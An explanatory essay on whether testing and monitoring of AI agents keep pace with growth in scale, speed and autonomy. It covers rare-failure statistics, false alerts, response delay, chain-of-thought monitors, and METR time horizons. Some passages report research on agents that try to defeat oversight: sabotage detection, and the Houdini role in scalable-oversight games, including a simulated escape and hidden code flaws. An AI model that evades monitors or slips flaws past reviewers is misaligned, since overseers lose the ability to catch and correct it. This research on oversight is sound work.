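# Whether monitoring and evaluation keep pace as AI systems grow in size, speed and autonomy

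## What testing and monitoring do, and what growth changes

People who build or use an artificial intelligence system learn about it mainly by testing it, usually before release, to find out what it can do and what it tends to do, and then by monitoring it in use. Both jobs are fairly simple for a system that gives one answer at a time to a person who reads it. But many current systems pursue a goal for hours or days, take many steps without asking anyone, and run in many copies at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models before release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that capabilities have advanced faster than several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

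Evaluation means testing a system under chosen conditions. Monitoring means checking what a system does while it is in use, either in time to stop it or soon afterwards. Investigation means using records to work out what a system did, once something has gone wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report UK AISI published in May 2026, groups all three as oversight. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation. That includes repeat tests on a live system and studies that finish months later. The narrower sense is better suited to questions about speed, because measurements that arrive months later come too late to stop what the system did.

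### What each kind of checking needs

An evaluation consists of tasks and a way to score the results. If every system solves all the tasks, or none of them, the scores don't distinguish between systems, so the tasks have to be of the right difficulty. A person or program must also be able to judge the results. This is easy for the total on an invoice and much harder for a long report or a large piece of software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that open-ended outputs often have no single correct answer to check against. The test also has to resemble real use. Rao and colleagues observe that most evaluators work in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and that an AI model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A passed test is therefore a sample of behaviour, and its value as evidence depends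 on how many times the testers ran it and how closely they matched real conditions.

Monitoring needs a readable record of what the system is doing, a reviewer who understands the record, and enough time and authority to step in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list for regulators: expertise, authority, a practical capacity to act, and information complete enough to reveal a problem. The capacity to act is easy to forget. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study of accountability for AI agents, points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them. If nobody can act on an alert before the damage happens, the alert only helps people start investigating sooner.

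Incident investigators have more time, but they need more information. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use accident-investigation methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to trace an incident back through a chain of causes. Some causes lie in how developers trained and set up the system, some in the circumstances (a vague request, a broken tool, a misleading web page), and some in how the system itself handled information, such as misunderstanding the user. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the system's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Someone with only the final output can see that something is wrong but can do little more than guess why.

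### A billing assistant and a fleet of coding agents

Suppose a telephone company puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about bills. An assistant here is a system that answers one request at a time within a narrow scope, with a person reading each answer. If a customer asks why this month's charge went up, the assistant checks the account and explains. The company can test it on old questions to which its accounts department knows the answers, and the record of a conversation fits on one screen. The customer is also a limited monitor, because she sees every answer but may not know when the assistant has quoted the wrong tariff.

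Suppose a software company runs two hundred coding agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. One agent is assigned to move a payment system to a new database and spends four days on it. It reads files, writes code, runs tests, looks at the errors and changes its plan. Its transcript, the full record of its reasoning text, tool calls and results, grows far longer than anyone at the company will read. The staff see only a proposed code change and a short summary.

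An AI system can cause trouble without hiding anything, and Ezell and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a customer-support agent looks up order histories through a software interface and usually gives accurate advice. Sometimes the interface's limit on requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives the customer generic advice instead. In the second, a coding agent leaves a bug in place because its scaffolding, the code that passes information between the model and its tools, failed to pass on some of the error messages. That agent could honestly but wrongly report that the work is finished. Someone who checked only the summary would miss the mistake, and would find it only by comparing the tool's full output with the part that reached the model.

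Much of the research on monitoring concerns systems that deceive. For instance, *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, starts from the need to detect sabotage. But honest systems are the more basic case, because reviewers can run short of time and tests can run out of hard tasks even when every system is candid. Preventing deception would not solve either problem. Candid systems can make oversight easier by reporting their own doubts, but they cannot report errors they have not noticed, and someone still has to read the reports. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring accordingly lists plain mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect.

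### What growth puts under strain

AI systems can grow in size, speed and autonomy. Size can mean either the scale of one model or the number of copies running at once, and these cause different problems.

Larger and more capable models are harder to evaluate. Tasks that used to separate good systems from bad ones become easy for all of them, so evaluators must keep finding harder ones, and the harder the task, the fewer people can tell whether the result is right. But a hard puzzle may still have an answer that anyone can check in a minute. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites work by Zhu and colleagues which finds that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. Much ordinary office work and programming is like that. An agent can produce a plausible database migration in an afternoon, but an engineer may need a week to be confident in it.

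Running more copies of a model strains reviewing capacity, even if no single copy becomes more capable. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a mismatch between what agents do and what one responsible person can supervise, which already exists with one person and one agent and becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many agents. Part of the problem is volume, and part is the way agents divide up work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that even when each agent's log is legible, the planning behind a decision may be spread across several agents and hand-offs, so that no single log contains all of it. When copies are used in different companies, a change in a widely used system can affect many firms at once, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that no one firm sees enough of the effects to recognise the pattern.

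This kind of growth is much easier to monitor in the billing assistant. A thousand more conversations a day adds a thousand short, independent records, each involving a customer. The company can read a small random sample and learn something about the rest.

Speed makes response delay a bigger problem. This is the time between an unwanted action and the moment someone or something stops it. A reviewer has to notice the action, understand it, decide what to do and halt the system. A faster agent doesn't shorten any of these steps, and it takes more actions in the meantime. A ten-minute delay matters little if an agent edits one file an hour, but a great deal if it sends a payment every second. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), another legal analysis, expresses doubt that the traditional remedies of emergency switches and rollbacks will always work on agents. Nobody can roll back the publication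 of a private file. Speed hardly matters for the billing assistant, because the customer still reads at her own pace and probably pays the bill days later.

As AI systems become more autonomous, they produce longer records, and people no longer read each answer. A chatbot gives one output per query, but Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent's user has to follow its reasoning, its choice of tools and their inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces, all of which arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Deployers can't solve this simply by testing more in advance, because agents work flexibly across many uses and nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. Thorough tests of multi-step behaviour also cost so much more than tests of single answers that Mitchell and colleagues consider reliable coverage unaffordable for most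 deployers. The tests themselves may need monitoring too. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now monitors its evaluations in real time.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rules out requiring human approval before every step in a long chain of actions. It recommends combining human approval at checkpoints chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action, supervision of the running system without approval of each step, review in batches, and help from AI. Close human oversight is also unlikely to return for an economic reason. Agents are valuable because they save human attention, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of the publicly visible controls around such systems. As people inspect agents less directly, checking shifts to the software around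 the agent. If that software only keeps a log, users have to find and prove errors themselves, when it is too late to intervene.

### What an overseer can look at

Nearly all current work on monitoring agents uses the terms "chain of thought" and "AI monitor". A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. For the coding agent, it might contain a plan for the migration, a guess at why a test failed, and a decision to try something else. An AI monitor is a language model that reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests blocking a flagged response, replacing it with a safer action, or reviewing it in more depth. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to use one advanced AI agent to watch another.

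AI monitors are the natural answer to a shortage of human readers because, like the agents they watch, they can be copied and work fast. But someone has to trust the monitors too, and *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that they face the same risks as the agents they watch. The objection has force, but how much depends on how often the monitors err, which people can measure. METR proposes to measure this and use the results to guide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs.

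UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* sorts what an overseer, human or AI, can examine into four categories. The two example systems differ greatly in how much of each they provide.

| What an overseer can look at | Billing assistant | Fleet of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) | A brief computation for each answer | Days of computation in each agent |
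| Chain of thought | A few lines, if any | Plans and reasoning throughout each run |
| External actions | A reply, perhaps an account lookup | Commands, file edits, test runs |
| Messages between agents | None | Requests, hand-offs and progress reports |

A model's actions, chain of thought and activations differ in how much they reveal. Actions are the hardest to do without, but Taylor, in a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, describes monitoring them alone as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient by itself. It works when an action is obviously harmful, such as a command that deletes the customer database, but it can miss an edit that rounds a sum the wrong way, because that looks like any other edit. The chain of thought may explain the edit if the text reflects what drives the model, which researchers dispute and are testing. Reading activations does not depend on what the model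 writes, but only the simpler methods have begun to enter production use.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from all this evidence what a system is doing. UK AISI's primer includes whether one can tell that the system is functioning as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as the extent to which an overseer can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The broader definition fits the honest coding agent better, because that agent never saw the bug and so committed no misconduct.

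### What "keeping pace" would mean

Whether oversight keeps pace is hard to assess without specifying what must not get worse. Three measures seem to cover most of what matters: error, resources and delay. For monitoring, error is the share of unwanted actions the monitor misses and the share of harmless actions it flags. Resources are the human time and computing used to check a given amount of work, and delay is the time taken to respond to an unwanted action. For evaluation, error is the extent to which the system behaves differently in use from what the test led people to expect. Resources are what evaluators use to build, run and judge the tasks, and delay is the time between a new model's arrival and a usable result. Oversight keeps pace if all of these hold steady or improve while models become more capable, copies multiply, and agents work faster and for longer on their own.

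Review speed, miss rate and cost have to hold steady together, because an organisation can nearly always protect one by letting another worsen. Reviewers who must clear every alert within a minute will miss more. A company can hire more reviewers to reduce misses, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the expense of oversight can undermine the reason for using agents at all. A company might gain little from a coding agent that needed an engineer to read along full-time, since the engineer could write the code instead.

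Even if a monitor's error rate stays constant, it may not be enough as a company runs more agents. If a monitor misses one in every hundred unwanted actions, and the company goes from two hundred agents to two thousand on the same kind of work, ten times as many unwanted actions will get past the monitor, although it is as accurate as before.

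## What calculation shows: rare failures, long tasks, false alarms and delay

Some limits on testing and monitoring can be calculated without measuring a real system. The calculations need only a few plausible figures for the billing assistant and the coding agents, and the assumption that failures are independent of each other. Failures in real systems are not independent, and some of the results do not hold when that assumption is dropped.

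### How little a clean test rules out

Suppose an evaluator runs a system n times and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

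This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But a billing assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day could pass this test and still quote the wrong tariff to ten customers a day. The telephone company needs 30,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to one customer a day. At one minute per trial, that takes five hours on a hundred machines.

The same test takes much more machine time for the coding agents. At one minute each, 3,000 trials take 50 machine-hours. At forty hours each, they take 120,000, and the software company's two hundred agents would have to work day and night for 25 days. A company in a hurry will be tempted to treat its customers' first 3,000 jobs as the test. Someone also has to grade the results. If an engineer needs a week to be confident in one database migration, grading 3,000 of them takes about sixty years of engineers' time. If graders check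 faster but recognise only half of the failures, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

Evaluators can estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples than plain repetition needs if they deliberately make failures more common among the samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more readily. They then weight each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. This technique, called importance sampling, matched estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for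 Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and devote more of the sampling to partial answers that look likely to end in failure.

A twentyfold saving would cut the coding agents' 120,000 machine-hours to 6,000. But Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering, and they leave longer interactions to future work. Even with the saving, testing for very rare failures would take too many trials. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which a billion users run agents continuously, so a one-in-a-billion failure would still happen many times. Plain testing would need three billion trials without a failure to rule out that rate.

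### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Another approach estimates rare failures from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer does. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises among the highest scores. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to predict how likely the behaviour is on the worst query in a much larger set.

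Suppose the telephone company tests its assistant on 1,000 questions. The worst question in a hundred has a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong tariff, and the worst in a thousand has a 1% chance. As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −3 and −2, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of questions grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the next two exponents are about −1.33 and −0.89, which give the worst question in 10,000 about a 5% chance of a wrong answer and the worst in 100,000 about a 13% chance.

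Jones and colleagues tested the extrapolation method on queries that ask for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual worst result. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had a larger average error, of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the extrapolation method, which is dangerous because underestimates make a developer feel safe.

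The method's two main weaknesses are that it rests on ten data points and assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They trace the error to random noise, to tails that curve away from the straight line, and to rare kinds of input missing from the test set. Better statistics cannot easily fix the last problem. If one customer in 50,000 has an old contract that combines two tariffs, a test of 1,000 questions will almost certainly include no such customer, and the other customers' scores may not help predict how the model handles that contract.

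Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures lie closer to the forecast line. In a game where a model has to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

Extrapolation also requires a probability for every test input. For a short answer, a developer can often compute this in a single pass through the model. When Jones and colleagues had to estimate it by sampling, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. That is practical for a chatbot, but a million forty-hour agent runs would take 40 million machine-hours, so for long tasks the method currently saves less than it seems to.

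### Small errors over long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that spoils the result, and errors are independent, a task of N steps fails with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ, or about 1% for 10 steps. The billing assistant needs perhaps three steps to look up an account, read the tariff and write a reply, so it would fail on about 0.3% of questions. A coding agent with the same error rate per step would fail on about 63% of migrations that take 1,000 steps.

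*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. If a system has accuracy p at each step, the longest task it completes with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99.9% accuracy it completes half of its 693-step tasks, and at 99.99% it completes half of its 6,931-step tasks. An improvement that is hard to detect on a short test therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator needs 30,000 steps without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.01%.

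Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to measured results from METR. METR estimates an agent's time horizon (the human working time of tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%) by fitting a curve to success against human task time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord argued that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explained the results about as well as METR's curve. Such an agent has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

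In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that allows the risk to change as the task proceeds. The risk is constant if the shape parameter k is 1 and falls over time if k is smaller. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent that completes half of its forty-hour tasks, assuming constant or falling risk gives very different estimates of how long a task it can complete reliably.

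| Required success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Ord adds that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the new one and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He concludes that these high-reliability horizons are deeply uncertain. They are the ones that matter to anyone who wants to give an agent unsupervised access to a payment system.

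It is unclear whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half 50%. The average chance of failure in the first hour is 30%. Among tasks of ten hours or more, nearly all the successes come from the easier kind, so each extra hour seems to carry only about a 10% chance of failure. The risk appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of the usual shape cannot rule it out, however much data they are based on.

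Zhao analyzed repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For some of the most capable models, the results suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task, so Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. A small open model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The main cause seems to have been the longer list of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains differ greatly from software projects, but the experiment gives a reason not to predict performance on long tasks from performance on short ones.

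### Five thousand alerts a day

About 290 coding agents that each act every five seconds around the clock take 5 million actions a day. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions would raise about 5,000 false alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, clearing them would require about 104 people working eight hours each, every day. The billing assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, so the same monitor would raise about ten false alerts, which one employee could clear in under two hours.

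The reviewers would also find few real problems. If one action in 100,000 is unwanted, or 50 a day, and the monitor catches 45 of them, fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Tests of monitors often hide this problem because they contain as many bad runs as good ones. On such a balanced test, a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones is correct in 90% of its alerts. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of this kind, uses a balanced set but then recalculates for a mix in which 8.1% of runs are bad. At that share, only 44% of alerts from the monitor in this example would be correct, and if one run in a thousand were bad, fewer than 1% would be.

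A monitor's false alarm rate can be much higher for whole runs than for single actions. By the same formula as for errors, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions will flag 63% of harmless thousand-step runs at least once. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports a false alarm rate on safe runs of 2.37% for a small model trained for the job, and 43% or more for the general-purpose models it lists.

### What happens before anyone can react

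A thousand agents that each act every five seconds take 200 actions a second. If it takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop them, they take 6,000 actions in that time. The billing assistant gives three or four answers in 30 seconds, each to a customer who has not yet acted on it.

All 6,000 actions are suspect only if the whole fleet shares the fault, for instance after a bad software update. If one agent goes wrong and the other 999 are fine, only six are suspect. But 30 seconds is optimistic for a human response. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on an alert, a single agent takes 120 more actions in that time, and the fleet takes 120,000.

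This also assumes that the reviewer starts at once. A hundred reviewers who each handle 48 alerts a day clear 4,800. If 5,000 arrive each day, the queue grows by 200 a day, and after a month each new alert waits more than a day. So a company that is slightly short of reviewers ends up with a long response delay, even if every reviewer works quickly.

The company can avoid the delay by checking actions before they take effect. *StepShield* requires this in its tests because a monitor that must see the damage first is of little use. A one-second automatic check on each action would slow an agent from one action every five seconds to one every six, which many companies would accept. A ten-minute human check on each action would bring the agent almost to a halt, so companies have to reserve human approval for the riskiest and least reversible actions, as the Singapore Consensus recommends.

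### Where the assumptions fail

An agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again, so repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. An evaluator who runs 300 tasks ten times each may therefore learn little more than from 300 trials. In that case, a record with no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate closer to 1% than to 0.1%. The 3/n rule still holds if n counts only independent trials.

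Clustering changes the result for long tasks more. A per-step error rate of 0.1% produces an average of one error per thousand steps, however the errors are distributed. If errors are independent, about 63% of thousand-step runs contain at least one, but if they arrive in clusters of ten, only about 10% do. There is some evidence that errors cluster. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in models' task histories and found that the models made more new errors when the history contained more. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reason before they answer.

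If a coding agent finds and repairs nine in ten of its own errors, its effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and a thousand-step task fails about 10% of the time instead of 63%. Self-correction is probably the best reason to distrust pessimistic predictions about long tasks. It doesn't change the 3/n bound, because a trial counts only the final result. It does little to reduce alerts, since a monitor may well flag a mistake that the agent was about to fix. It also doesn't help with delay when the mistake may be hard to reverse, such as a payment to the wrong account.

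*Copies of one model fail together.* The average number of failures stays the same, but the company may see none for months and then hundreds in an afternoon. This makes delay a more serious problem, because when a fault is shared, all 6,000 actions are suspect. It can also save reviewers work, since five hundred alerts with one cause need only one investigation, provided someone notices the connection. Tests of a single copy are also a limited guide to how interacting agents behave. In one scenario of *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a prediction from a single agent overestimated the group's average by 0.18 even though no adversary was present.

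*AI reviewers get cheaper.* This objection most weakens the calculation about alerts. If a second AI monitor correctly dismisses 99% of the 5,000 false alerts, 50 remain, and one person can read them in a day. But the second monitor will also dismiss some real problems. If each monitor flags 90% of the real problems and their errors are independent, only 81% get past both to the person. AI reviewers also work in seconds, which shortens the delay, and they could take over much of the grading that would otherwise occupy engineers for sixty years, but they can't shorten a forty-hour trial.

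The company also has to test the cheap reviewer. To show that it wrongly dismisses at most 1% of real problems, the reviewer must dismiss none of about 300 real problems. When fewer than 1% of alerts are real, people have to read more than 33,000 alerts to find that many, which takes about 700 working days. Planting known errors is much quicker, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

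### When overseer and system both improve

AI reviewers and the systems they review are both improving. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the contest between them as a game in which an overseer, the Guard, plays against a system that tries to defeat oversight, the Houdini. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal and a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower.

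A model's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with a public ranking of chatbots. The rating is flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line. It goes flat again once the model plays as well as anyone can, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. As models improve, the side with the steeper line benefits more. If 100 points of general ability add 100 points to the Guard's rating and 50 to the Houdini's, progress favours the Guard.

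The slopes differed between the four games. In a debate game, where the Guard judges two AI debaters, stronger models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters. Guards also gained more from ability than Houdinis did in the party game Mafia and in a simulated escape from an AI company. Houdinis gained more in a game about hidden flaws in computer code, but stronger models mainly got better at writing flawed code that still worked. When the code did work, their flaws were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the Guard.

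Engels and colleagues then ask whether a weak overseer can oversee a much stronger system through a chain, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one and then becomes the next overseer. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, but faces one that is 800 points more able, and that both lines have a slope of 1. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 33% of the time. Splitting it into five lowers the total slightly, because every step has to succeed and the chances multiply, as they do in a long task. With the fitted slopes and a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chains succeed in 52% of cases for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time, and in 9% to 14% for the other three games.

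These percentages should not be applied to honest systems, because every game includes an adversary. An honest coding agent is not trying to get its bugs past the reviewer, which should make oversight easier than in the games. But a capable agent removes the mistakes it can find itself, and if the reviewer is a similar model, it is likely to miss the ones that remain.

The general shape of the model doesn't depend on an adversary, and it distinguishes the two reference cases fairly well. A correct bill can't be improved, so the reviewer of a billing assistant soon reaches the upper plateau, where a more capable assistant is no harder to check. Software has no obvious such plateau. The outcome for the coding agents depends on whether models improve faster at writing software or at finding its flaws, which has to be measured.

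## How capability tests have held up over time

Most capability tests reach saturation within a few years, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of subjects from astronomy to law, went from difficult for the leading models to no longer useful for comparing them in about five years. Lee (2026) traces its scores in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a system that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so the differences between them could be chance, and AI companies have stopped reporting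 the results.

SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for other reasons. In this test, a model repairs a real fault in an open-source program, and automated tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value. The research group Epoch AI gives two reasons on its page about the benchmark (September 2026): some of the problems were in models' training data, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A high score could therefore come partly from memory, and a correct repair could be marked as a failure. Newer coding tests use other standards. FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it.

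Saturation matters much less for the billing assistant. If the assistant answers every old billing question correctly, the telephone company has the result it wanted, and only the number of questions limits what the company can conclude. It does not need to know how far the assistant's abilities extend beyond billing. The software company will want to give its coding agents longer jobs as they improve, so it has to find out where they start to fail.

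### Human time as a scale

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one interrupts the record of scores over time. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU from early 2025, rose from 13.4% at its release to 44.7% by April 2026. But Lee points out that there is no obvious way to compare scores on the two tests.

METR's time horizon was an attempt to get around this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale by measuring how long they take people. On that scale, GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, so one chart can show both.

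METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and get generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human baseline is two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, but that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

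Next, an agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In the form that METR gives in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

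Each model has two fitted parameters, h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed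 on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the upper bound disappears

The fit works only if a model fails some of the tasks. Suppose β is 1 and a model attempts three tasks that take people 8, 16 and 32 hours. The table shows the probability of two outcomes for each value of the model's true horizon in the left column.

| True 50% horizon | Solves the 8-hour task, fails the others | Solves all three |
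|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 27% | 3% |
| 32 hours | 13% | 27% |
| 320 hours | 0.4% | 84% |
| 3,200 hours | 0.005% | 98% |

If the model fails the two longer tasks, the evaluator can be fairly sure that its horizon is well below 320 hours. If it solves all three, the evaluator can rule out a horizon below about ten hours, because a model with a horizon that short would do so less than 5% of the time. But the evaluator can't set an upper limit, because a longer horizon always fits the results better.

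A single extra task can restore the upper bound on the model's horizon. If the evaluator adds a second 32-hour task and the model fails it, a horizon of 3,200 hours would give these results only about 1% of the time, compared with 13% for a horizon of 32 hours. But the bound then depends on that one task, and it would be lost if the task's grader turned out to be broken.

METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It recalculates the horizon many times on random selections of its task families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When a model still fails only a handful of tasks, some selections leave most of them out and produce very long horizons. A saturated time-horizon suite therefore has an interval that widens upwards, rather than a cluster of scores near 93% as on MMLU.

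### From fourteen long tasks to a working week

METR's first time-horizon chart, published in March 2025, showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people around 50 minutes about half the time. It also showed that the length of tasks models could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate.

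In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates of how long people would take for the other 26.

The new tasks also changed the estimates for models METR had already tested. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also moved its tests to different software, which had a smaller effect. The doubling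 time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although that comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

The enlarged suite was adequate for only a few weeks. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the result as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had first published a figure of about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the original figure to 8 or 20 hours.

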